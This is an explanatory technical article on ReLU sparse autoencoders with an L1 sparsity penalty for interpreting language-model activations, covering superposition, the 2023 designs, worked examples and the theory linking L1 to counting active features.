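# The ReLU sparse autoencoder with an L1 sparsity penalty

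## What sparse autoencoders are for and the terms needed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Researchers use it in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's inner workings produce its behaviour. They hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal language, so that a list of the active directions shows what the model has detected in a text. The version that later work treats as the baseline dates from 2023 and combines a very simple encoder with a penalty on the total activity of its hidden units.

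### Activation vectors and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a list of d numbers for each token, called the activation vector and written x. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small one-layer transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron, the block that contains a transformer's neurons) had 512 neurons, so their activations for each token formed a vector with d = 512.

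Looking for what makes each neuron fire mostly fails as a way to read such a vector, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in that small model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A high value on one of them does not show which of these things was in the input.

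In other parts of a transformer, there is little reason to expect single entries to mean anything. The main example is the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. If we rotated the whole space and undid the rotation in the weights that follow, the entries would change but the model would compute the same outputs.

### Superposition

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in activation space. Nobody has a fully satisfying definition of which properties count. Elhage and colleagues considered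 three definitions and tentatively chose the properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. For n directions, the largest overlap between any two (the absolute cosine of the angle between them) is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use this bound to judge how well a set of directions spreads out. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the bound is about 0.04, which corresponds to an angle of a little under 88 degrees. An arrangement that reached this bound, if one exists for those numbers, would hold eight times as many directions as dimensions, with every pair nearly perpendicular.

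But the overlap causes interference. A later layer reads a feature by projecting x onto the feature's direction, and the projection also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction is not exactly perpendicular. If only a few features are active on any one token, the interference is small, and a non-linear step can remove it.

The smallest case, two features sharing a single number, shows how much the non-linear step matters. If one feature pushes the number up and the other pushes it down, a ReLU, the function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, can tell the two apart except when both are active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the error of a ReLU readout vanishes as the features become rarer, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

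Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

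So superposition does occur in some networks, but whether it describes large language models is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results carried over, and four years later *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses. Polysemantic neurons alone are weak evidence of superposition because, as Shi and colleagues point out, perfectly perpendicular features also produce them if the feature directions do not line up with the neurons.

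Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common features, never present together, that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model can predict that feature's token with certainty, but must otherwise divide its probability evenly among three tokens. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always divides its probability between two tokens, which gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. The group had also trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They stopped trying to build models with monosemantic neurons and turned to decomposing the activations of models already trained.

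### The decomposition

What they looked for was a way to write each activation vector as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

where b is a constant vector, each d_i is a direction of length one, and each f_i is a non-negative number that is zero for most i. The explainer *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* has an invented example: a model produces the word "prince" because its activation is 2 times a royal direction, plus 0.5 times a male direction, plus 3 times a young one.

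The set of directions is called the dictionary. In a sparse autoencoder, each direction belongs to one hidden unit, called a latent, and f_i is that latent's activation. The list of activations, f, is the code for x. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more latents than x has entries (m > d), and the ratio m/d is the expansion factor. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with expansion factors from 1 to 256, which for their model meant 512 to 131,072 latents, and focused mostly on one with 4,096.

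A latent is learned in training and need not correspond to any feature of the model. One latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary tracks Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. The match is good but imperfect, because the latent is inactive on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", and a different latent is active on exactly those instances.

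Overcompleteness (m > d) generally gives a vector infinitely many exact codes, because the equation supplies only d conditions for m unknown activations. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the point (1/3, 0). So does a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. If at most two of the three strengths can be above zero, only the dark red remains.

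However, the answer is unique only because we assume sparsity. If the colour really was salmon, the sparse answer is wrong, and we can't detect the mistake from the point (1/3, 0). The same holds for activations. An SAE finds a model's features only to the extent that they really are sparse and add up linearly, and Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features.

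### Norms and measures

Three ways of measuring the size of a vector come up constantly. Take the code f = (0, 3, 0, 0, 4).

- Its L0 is 2, the number of non-zero entries. (Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, but everyone treats the name as if it were.)
- Its L1 norm is 7, the sum of the absolute values. Latent activations are never negative, so for them this is the plain sum.
- Its L2 norm is 5, the ordinary length: the square root of 9 + 16.

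The set of active latents, here the second and the fifth, is the support of the code. Halving every entry of f halves the L1 and L2 norms but leaves the L0 and the support unchanged. Sparsity usually means L0, and papers report its average over many tokens. Training instead penalises the L1 norm, multiplied by a weight λ called the L1 coefficient.

Reconstruction error is the squared L2 norm of the difference between the SAE's input x and its output x̂, written ||x − x̂||². For x = (3, 1, 2, 0) and x̂ = (2, 1, 2, 1), the squared differences sum to 2. Some papers average over the d entries instead, which gives 0.5 here. This changes the scale of λ, so a λ used with the averaged error must be multiplied by d before it can be compared with one used with the sum.

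Raw error also depends on the scale of a model's activations. The fraction of variance unexplained removes that dependence by dividing the total squared error by the total squared error from always predicting the mean activation vector. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean. Lowering λ generally reduces error and raises L0. The sparsity–reconstruction frontier is the curve of the best reconstruction reached at each L0.

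Even a small reconstruction error can harm the model's predictions, so researchers also run the model to measure loss recovered. This measure compares the model's prediction loss in three conditions: with the activations x unchanged, with x replaced by x̂, and with x set to zero.

loss recovered = (loss with deletion − loss with x̂) / (loss with deletion − loss untouched)

If the loss is 3.0 with the MLP intact, 4.0 with its activations deleted and 3.21 with the SAE's reconstruction in their place, the SAE has recovered 79 per cent of the loss added by deletion. Bricken and colleagues report that percentage for their dictionary of 4,096 latents, and 94.5 per cent for their dictionary of 131,072. They consider such percentages overestimates, because a model with its whole MLP deleted is a very weak baseline. They got similarly high percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a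 small MLP.

A latent's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. Typical densities in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary ranged from about one token in a million to one in a thousand. The densities of all latents add up to the average L0, so 4,096 latents with a mean density of 0.001 would give about four active latents per token.

None of these quantities measures whether a latent means anything to a person. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would measure this, but found none they trusted more than human judgement. One author therefore scored a sample of 162 latents and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Automated scoring, in which a language model describes a latent and then predicts its activity from the description, allows much larger samples but needs caution. Shi and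 colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points came close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### From sparse coding to the papers of 2023

The mathematics is much older than language models. In 1996 the vision researchers Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a dictionary of elements to rebuild small patches of natural photographs, using only a few elements for each patch. After training, the elements resembled short, localised edges, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Olshausen and Field called the approach sparse coding, and the general problem of learning such a dictionary is called dictionary learning.

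Researchers had already studied superposition in word embeddings, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* credits the toy models of Elhage and colleagues with starting the effort to apply dictionary learning to it. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, posted an interim report on a very simple method that used an autoencoder with an L1 penalty. The method worked on synthetic data but struggled on a real language model. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* repeats the work on synthetic data and mentions that Trenton Bricken of the AI company Anthropic had also done so. It describes the trio's follow-up, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, as promising, at least for extremely small models.

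Two papers followed in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September. They applied the method mainly to the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their latents got better automated scores than neurons or directions found by older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last. The paper appeared at a machine-learning conference the next year with its authors in a different order, so some works cite it as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published the second paper in October 2023.

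The two groups worked independently of each other, but neither developed its design independently of the interim report. Cunningham and colleagues, who included Sharkey, built directly on it, and Bricken and colleagues describe their autoencoder as similar to Sharkey's. The two groups' agreement is good evidence that the method works for more than one group.

### Why an autoencoder

Given the directions, classical dictionary learning runs a separate search for the sparse code that best rebuilds each activation vector x. Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time), so the classical methods use a greedy search or optimise an easier version of the problem. An autoencoder replaces the search with one pass through a fixed encoder, consisting of a matrix multiplication, a bias and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods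 before choosing the autoencoder, a weaker method, and gave two reasons.

One reason they used an autoencoder was that it could easily handle the 8 billion activation vectors they trained on to catch rare features. But the autoencoder itself can still become very large. They estimated that an expansion factor of 100 on a single layer of 10,000 neurons would require about 20 billion parameters.

The other reason was a worry that classical methods might be strong enough to recover features that are present in the activations but that the model itself cannot extract. Explaining the model in terms of those features would be misleading. The model's next step is typically a matrix multiplication followed by a simple non-linearity, so an encoder of the same kind should be able to extract about as much as the model can.

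Later theory supports the premise that the two kinds of readout differ in strength. In the models that Shi and colleagues review, a linear map can recover every combination of active features only if the layer's width grows almost with the square of the number of active features. Sparse optimisation can recover them with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse a one-step ReLU readout of features that are either on or off. They prove that this readout identifies every set of active features up to a size on the order of √d when the feature directions are spread as evenly as possible. For random sets and a broader class of well-spread directions, the guarantee extends to sets of about d/log n features.

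It is less clear whether one step is the right limit. A deep model has many layers after the one under study and could in principle use several of them to separate features that a single step cannot. An encoder limited to one step may therefore miss features that the model uses.

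## The 2023 design, part by part

The baseline is the autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues described. It turns an activation vector x into a code f, and the code into a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts two matrices and two bias vectors to make this loss as small as possible, on average over the data:

loss = ||x − x̂||² + λ||f||₁

For the dictionary of 4,096 latents on 512 neurons, the parameters have these shapes:

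| Parameter | Shape | Job |
|---|---|---|
| b_d, the decoder bias | 512 | The point from which the code measures x, and the output when no latent is active |
| W_e, the encoder | 4,096 × 512 | One row per latent, which the network multiplies with x − b_d to score the input |
| b_e, the encoder bias | 4,096 | One number per latent, which sets its firing threshold |
| W_d, the decoder | 512 × 4,096 | One column per latent, the direction it adds to the output |

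That comes to about 4.2 million numbers, nearly all of them in the two matrices. The dictionary of 131,072 latents has about 134 million. The transformer under study was much smaller than that. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by one of Cunningham's co-authors, estimates that it had roughly 13 million parameters, most of them in the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back.

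The columns of W_d have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the activations to match.

### The encoder and its thresholds

Subtracting b_d leaves the position of x relative to a fixed point. The encoder then takes the dot product of that difference with each of its rows, adds the latent's bias and applies the ReLU. If w_i is the row for latent i, then

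f_i = max(0, w_i·(x − b_d) + b_e,i)

Latent i's activation is above zero only if w_i·(x − b_d) is greater than −b_e,i, so the threshold is the encoder bias with its sign flipped. With a bias of −0.5, a dot product of 0.4 gives an activation of 0, and a dot product of 0.9 gives 0.4, the amount by which it exceeds the threshold of 0.5.

The threshold filters out interference. If it is higher than the small amounts that other active features add to the dot product, the latent stays at zero when its own feature is absent. But the threshold also keeps the latent at zero when its feature is present and weak, and lowers its activation when the feature is strong. A longer row w_i can make up for this reduction at only one strength of the feature.

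How often a latent fires depends on its threshold and on how the data's dot products with its row are distributed. A commenter on Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* noted that in the run Bricken and colleagues plotted, the very rare latents had large negative biases, as one would expect. In Nanda's autoencoder, the very rare latents did not have larger negative biases than the others. So a latent's bias alone is a poor guide to how often it fires.

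### The shared bias

The same vector b_d appears at both ends of the network. At the input end, it adds nothing to what the network can compute, because

W_e(x − b_d) + b_e = W_e x + (b_e − W_e b_d)

and an ordinary encoder bias could absorb the whole bracket. *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours* points out this equivalence. Any benefit from the subtraction must therefore come from training: it changes where the network starts, and it makes the input and output ends move together.

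At the output, however, the bias is useful. Without it, the network would output the zero vector whenever no latent was active, and latents would have to reconstruct whatever part of x is the same on every token. Suppose the average activation vector has length 3 and λ is 0.5. A latent pointing along that average would have an activation of about 3 on a typical token, which would add 1.5 to the loss while carrying no information about the text. The decoder bias supplies the same vector without any penalty. This was particularly important for Bricken and colleagues because they took their activations after the MLP's own ReLU. Those activations were never negative, so every neuron that fired at all had an average above zero.

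Their evidence for the shared bias comes from toy data with a bias, on which the autoencoder failed to produce certain plots from their earlier work ("bounce plots") until they added a learned bias to both the encoder input and the decoder output. They warn that they settled on their changes to the standard autoencoder at different times, and that they support those changes with intuition and anecdotes rather than rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one part at a time). Cunningham and colleagues had no decoder bias and still found interpretable latents in residual streams. The output bias is well motivated, especially for MLP activations, but nobody had shown that the method depends on it.

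Bricken and colleagues initialize b_d to the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. They probably chose it because a few extreme vectors hardly move it. In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. For the values 0, 1, 1, 2 and 96, the median is 1, while the mean is 20. After initialization, training can move b_d anywhere.

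### What follows from using a ReLU

A ReLU outputs exactly zero for a latent below its threshold, so that latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and we can list the ones that do. A sigmoid's output is always above zero, so every latent would contribute a little to every reconstruction and L0 would always equal m. The drawback of the ReLU is that a latent at zero receives no training signal from that input. A latent that is at zero on every input stops learning and becomes a dead latent.

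A ReLU also never outputs a negative number, so the decoder can add its columns but can't subtract them. Classical sparse coding allows negative coefficients, so a coefficient of −2 on a direction means two units the opposite way. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) give the example of an axis that runs from "pressure too low" to "pressure too high". A signed code needs one direction for this axis, while a ReLU code needs two latents with opposite columns.

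The pair of latents can do everything that one signed coefficient can. Let t be the position on the axis and d the direction of high pressure, and give one latent the value ReLU(t) and the other ReLU(−t). The output is

ReLU(t)·d + ReLU(−t)·(−d) = t·d

At most one of the two latents is active at a time, so the L0 and L1 norms are the same as for the signed code. The only disadvantage is a larger dictionary. Wieciech and colleagues calculate that if a fraction p of all features come in opposite pairs, a signed dictionary could be smaller by a fraction p/2. For example, if one feature in five belongs to a pair, a signed dictionary could have 10 per cent fewer latents.

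They then built a signed autoencoder and tested it at three places in each of two language models. They compared it with a non-negative autoencoder twice as wide, of a later type that computes which latents fire separately from how strongly they fire. The signed one reconstructed the activations at least as well at three of the six places, and its R² (the fraction of variance explained) came within 0.025 at the other three. This suggests that the ReLU wastes space, though much of the saving may come from putting two unrelated things on opposite sides of one latent, which would bring back the polysemantic neuron on a small scale. In a blinded audit, they rarely found a nameable opposition between a signed latent's two sides. Changing the value of a single signed latent inside the model did steer it in both directions, whereas pairs of "opposite" non-negative latents did not work this way.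 The ReLU's restriction therefore seems fairly harmless for reading a code but may matter more for steering a model along an axis.

Non-negativity also limits which vectors a dictionary can reach. Reaching every point in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 columns, rather than the d independent columns that are enough with signed coefficients, because non-negative combinations of the columns must also produce the opposite of each column. In two dimensions, this means at least three columns, spread around the circle so that no half-plane contains them all.

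### What the loss counts

The first term of the loss is a squared error on the activations. In Bricken and colleagues' four-feature example, the prediction loss rewarded polysemantic units, but they argue that squared error doesn't necessarily do so. Monosemantic and polysemantic units may achieve the same squared error, and for some distributions of feature importance, monosemantic units may achieve a lower one. They hoped that adding a sparsity penalty would stop the dictionary from developing superposition of its own.

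Neither term uses the studied model's output. Because training ignores how a latent's direction affects the model's predictions, Bricken and colleagues could use those effects as a separate check on what the latent means. But the loss also treats errors as equally bad whether or not they affect the predictions. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average prediction loss) rose from 25 to 40.

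Some of what the autoencoder reconstructs can't affect the model's predictions. Nanda's replication used a model with 2,048 neurons that feed into a residual stream of 512 dimensions. The next matrix multiplication therefore discards at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neuron activations, but errors in them still count fully towards the autoencoder's loss. The original model had the same proportions, with 512 neurons feeding into 128 dimensions. Nanda suggested training on the MLP's output instead, which would also make the autoencoder a quarter of the size.

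The coefficient in the second term, λ||f||₁, is easy to copy incorrectly. Bricken and colleagues print the formula with the full squared length of the error, as above, but explain in a note that they average the squared error over the vector's entries while summing the L1 term. With 512 entries, a coefficient of 0.001 in their setup corresponds to 0.512 in the formula.

### An example with three latents

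In an example with two input dimensions and b_d set to zero, the decoder has three columns of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Two codes reconstruct the input x = (1.2, 1.6) exactly.

| Code f | Reconstruction | L0 | L1 norm | Loss at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 2.8 | 0 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) | 1 | 2.0 | 0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 |

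Squared error alone can't separate the two codes. The L1 penalty can, because it measures the distance travelled along the columns: 1.2 along one axis and 1.6 along the other is a longer route than 2 along the diagonal. Blends of the two codes are also exact. If the third activation is t, the code is (1.2 − 0.6t, 1.6 − 0.8t, t), and its L1 norm is 2.8 − 0.4t, which falls steadily until t reaches 2 and the first two latents switch off together. (The lowest possible loss is slightly below 1.0, because trimming the third activation to 1.75 saves more penalty than it adds in error. This is the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.)

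So far we have chosen the codes by hand, but the autoencoder has to compute them in one step. The obvious encoder, whose rows equal the decoder's columns and whose biases are zero, does this badly. The rows' dot products with x are 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so all three latents fire. The reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), twice the input, and the loss is 4 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 6.4.

A better encoder has the rows (1, −0.75), (−4/3, 1) and (10/9, 10/9), with biases of 0, 0 and −10/9. The input (1.2, 1.6) now gives the desired (0, 0, 2). The input (1, 0) gives (1, 0, 0), and (0, 1) gives (0, 1, 0), because the third latent's bias is just low enough to keep it at zero for both. However, if we halve the first input to (0.6, 0.8), the third latent is 0.44 when it should be 1, because the bias that prevents false activations also removes more than half of this correct one.

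This encoder is possible only because its rows may differ from the decoder's columns. With tied weights, the rows and columns must match, so only the biases can keep latents at zero.

All three columns in this example point up or to the right, so no non-negative code can produce an input such as (−1, 0). To produce it, the network would have to change b_d or reverse one of the columns.

### The two recipes

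The two 2023 papers shared a wide hidden layer, the ReLU and the L1 penalty, but they differed in most other respects.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | A one-layer transformer |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream, d = 512 or 1,024 | MLP neurons, d = 512 |
| Expansion factor | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 (512 to 131,072 latents) |
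| Encoder and decoder | Tied | Untied |
| Biases | Encoder bias only | Encoder bias, and b_d at both ends |
| L1 coefficient | 0.00086 in the main interpretability comparison | Several values, with the squared error averaged |
| Training data | 5–50 million activation vectors, usually in 1–3 passes | 8 billion activation vectors, without repeats |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.001 | Adam, 1 million steps of 8,192 vectors |
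| Dead latents | Left alone | Restarted at intervals during training |

The coefficient in the first column, 0.00086, may need conversion. Cunningham and colleagues print a summed squared error, and if their code matched that formula, the coefficient can be used as is. If the code averaged the error, as in the other paper, the comparable figure for a 512-entry vector would be about 0.44.

The largest practical difference is that Bricken and colleagues used at least 160 times as much data. Cunningham and colleagues could finish a run in under an hour on a single graphics processor, and they made ten passes over the data for their main interpretability comparison. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made latents subjectively sharper and that avoiding repeats was important. They collected activations from 40 million stretches of text, took 250 tokens from each and shuffled them, so that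 each training batch drew on many different texts.

The first recipe had mixed success on MLP layers. With twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the latents were active enough for automated scoring, although the early layers did better. The second recipe worked well on an MLP layer, but unlike the first, it used untied weights, an extra bias, restarts for dead latents and far more data, and it was applied to a model with only one layer. These differences make it hard to credit any one part of the design.

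Nanda's replication kept the untied weights but used 2 billion tokens, a quarter of the original amount, and restarted unused latents by giving them new random weights. Nanda later discovered that a bug had let the decoder columns drift away from length one. More than half of the dictionary consisted of very rare latents that seemed uninterpretable, but six of the first eight other latents he looked at seemed to make sense. This small, informal sample suggests that interpretable latents don't depend on matching every detail of the original design.

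## Why an L1 penalty stands in for counting active features

In the example with three latents, the L1 penalty had to favour the code with one active latent over the code with two, because all the columns have length one. A code that reconstructs x exactly from a single column therefore has an L1 norm equal to the length of x, and no other exact code has a smaller norm. When the sparsest code has two or more active latents, however, the code with the smallest L1 norm may use more columns than necessary.

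For example, let x = (5, 5, 5), and suppose the dictionary has five columns of length one. Two exact codes for x are:

| Columns used | Activations | L0 | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1/√2, 1/√2) | 5 and 7.07 | 2 | 12.07 |
| (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) | 3, 3 and 3 | 3 | 9 |

The second code has the lowest L1 norm of any exact code in this dictionary, but the first has fewer active latents. So penalising the L1 norm is not the same as penalising the number of active latents.

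Researchers want a low L0, but gradient descent can't minimise L0 directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and an exact search is NP-hard. They usually justify using the L1 norm instead on the grounds that it is the closest convex function to L0, at least for activations between 0 and 1, and that minimising it still sets many activations to exactly zero. This argument holds for a fixed dictionary, but an SAE learns its dictionary and encoder together, so convexity is no longer much of a reason to choose L1.

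### Why not penalise L0 itself

For one latent, the count is 0 when the activation is 0 and 1 when the activation is anything above that. Lowering an activation from 0.50 to 0.49 leaves the count at 1. Gradient descent moves each weight according to the slope of the loss, and here the slope is zero, so a penalty on L0 would give the weights no push towards sparsity. (At an activation of exactly zero, the count jumps and has no slope at all.)

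Exhaustive search for the best set of latents is infeasible at this scale. There are about 12 trillion ways to choose four latents out of 4,096, and the search would have to try them all for each of the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, explain that the time an exhaustive search takes grows exponentially with the number of columns. NP-hardness only concerns the worst case, though, and some cases are easy, including those covered by the recovery theorems below.

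### The closest convex function

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Convex functions are easy to minimise because if no nearby point is lower than the current one, no point anywhere is lower.

When all activations lie between 0 and 1, the L1 norm is the closest convex function to L0 that never exceeds it. To prove this, let h be any convex function of the code that never exceeds L0. For a given code f, draw a random code of ones and zeros in which latent i is 1 with probability f_i. These random codes average out to f, so by convexity h(f) is at most the average of h over them. Because h never exceeds L0, that average is at most the average number of ones, which is f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m, the L1 norm of f. So h never exceeds the L1 norm. The L1 norm is itself convex and never exceeds L0 on this range, so it is the largest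 such function, called the convex envelope of L0.

The argument gives the L1 norm itself only if activations lie between 0 and 1. If they can go up to 20, it gives the L1 norm divided by 20. If they have no upper limit, the largest convex function that stays below L0 is zero everywhere, which is useless as a penalty. An SAE's latents have no fixed upper limit, and their typical strengths differ. For the penalty to approximate a count, a latent that reaches 20 would need a smaller weight than one that never exceeds 1, but the baseline gives all latents the same λ. A strong activation therefore adds more to the penalty than a weak one, though L0 counts them equally.

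We can also place L1 in a family of penalties that add up f_i^p for some power p. As p approaches zero, the sum approaches L0. Bruckstein and colleagues point out that every p between 0 and 1 gives a concave function of each activation's size, and a minimisation problem that is very difficult in general. At p = 2 the problem is convex and easy, but the solutions are not sparse. L1 is the one member of the family that is convex and also produces sparse solutions. (Some later SAEs use non-convex penalties anyway.)

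### Where the exact zeros come from

The three-latent example shows the difference between p = 1 and p = 2. Along its line of exact codes, (1.2 − 0.6t, 1.6 − 0.8t, t), the L1 norm was lowest at the end, t = 2, where only the third latent is active. The squared L2 norm is 4 − 4t + 2t², which is lowest in the middle, at t = 1, where the code is (0.6, 0.8, 1) and all three latents are active.

The non-negative codes with an L1 norm of at most r form a pyramid-like region with a flat outer face and corners on the axes. If we increase r until the region first touches the set of exact codes, it usually does so at a corner or along an edge, where some activations are zero. The non-negative codes with an L2 norm of at most r form part of a ball. The ball's surface has no corners, so its shape does not favor points of contact where activations are zero.

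The slope of the penalty at zero gives the same result. Raising an activation from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01λ under L1 but only 0.0001λ under a squared penalty. The slope of a squared penalty is close to zero near the origin, so even a tiny improvement in reconstruction is enough to switch a latent on. Under L1, the improvement must exceed λ per unit of activation, even at zero.

Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, compared the L1 and L2 norms on artificial signals. Basis pursuit is their name for finding the exact code with the lowest L1 norm. One signal combined six elements of a much larger dictionary: a spike, a sine wave and four short oscillations close together in time and frequency. The exact code with the lowest L2 norm spread the signal over every element that overlapped any of the six. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the element that best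 matches the remainder, handled the spike and the sine wave fairly well but made mistakes on the four oscillations. Basis pursuit identified all six elements correctly. Another signal was the sum of two sine waves of nearly the same frequency. Basis pursuit separated them, while the greedy method first chose a frequency between the two and never recovered from that mistake.

These signals were sums of a few dictionary elements. For an arbitrary vector, L1 gives a much weaker result. Chen and colleagues show that basis pursuit is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that always has a solution with at most d non-zero entries, and typically exactly d. In Bricken and colleagues' model, that would mean 512 active latents on a typical vector. The L1 penalty can reduce L0 to a handful only if the activations are already close to sparse sums, or if we accept some reconstruction error.

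### Soft thresholding and the ReLU

Once we allow some error, the solution for a single latent fits on one line. Let its column be d, with length one, and let g = d·x be the dot product of the column with the input. (Here and below, b_d is zero. Otherwise, x − b_d takes the place of x.) The loss is

||x − f d||² + λf = ||x||² − 2fg + f² + λf

Its slope with respect to f is 2f − 2g + λ, which is zero at f = g − λ/2. If g is below λ/2, that value is negative. The loss then rises from f = 0 onwards, so the best allowed activation is 0. Together, the two cases give

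f = max(0, g − λ/2)

This is a ReLU applied to g with a bias of −λ/2. Signal-processing researchers call the operation soft thresholding, and their version treats negative values in the same way, moving them up towards zero by λ/2. (In Bruckstein and colleagues' formulas, the threshold is λ rather than λ/2 because they halve the squared error.)

With λ = 0.5, the three kinds of penalty lead to these activations:

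| g | L1 penalty, λf | Squared penalty, λf² | Penalty of λ per active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.33 | 2 |

The squared penalty divides every activation by 1.5, so it never reduces a positive activation to zero. A penalty on the count sets the latent to zero if g is below √λ, about 0.71, and otherwise leaves g unchanged. The L1 penalty also produces zeros, but it lowers every surviving activation by 0.25. This shrinkage remained in the 2023 papers' autoencoders.

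The formula extends to many latents if their columns are orthonormal, meaning that they have length one and are all perpendicular. The squared error then contains no products of two different activations, so the loss splits into a separate problem for each latent. The solution for the whole code is

f = ReLU(W_dᵀx − λ/2)

with λ/2 subtracted from every entry. This is precisely a ReLU encoder with tied weights and the same bias for all latents, so one pass through it solves the L1 problem exactly. Statisticians know the same result from the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection* (1996) as a form of linear regression with a limit on the sum of the absolute coefficients. That paper points out that for orthonormal predictors, the lasso's solution has the same form as the soft thresholding that Donoho and Johnstone had applied to wavelet coefficients.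 For a fixed dictionary, finding the SAE's best code is a lasso problem with non-negative coefficients, in which the columns are the predictors and x is the response.

### What changes when columns overlap

An overcomplete dictionary always has some columns that overlap. In that case, the best activation for latent i depends on the other latents:

f_i = max(0, d_i·(x − Σ_{j≠i} f_j d_j) − λ/2)

The dot product is now with the part of x that the other latents leave unexplained. A single pass can't evaluate this formula because it depends on the other activations, which must be computed first.

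In the three-latent example with λ = 0.5, the encoder from the orthonormal formula gives the code (0.95, 1.35, 1.75), with a loss of about 3.99. The best code is (0, 0, 1.75), with a loss of about 0.94. The encoder gets the third activation right but leaves the other two latents active, because its single pass does not adjust them for the third latent, which already accounts for nearly all of x.

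Classical algorithms handle this by repeating the step. Bruckstein and colleagues describe iterated shrinkage, which starts from a code of zeros. Each pass computes the reconstruction error, adds the error's dot product with each column to that latent's activation, and applies soft thresholding. In our example, the first pass gives (0.95, 1.35, 1.75) again, which overshoots. The second pass correctly switches off the first two latents but also cuts the third to 0.10, and the third pass moves most of the way back to the first result. The algorithm therefore sets the size of each step, and it may need many steps.

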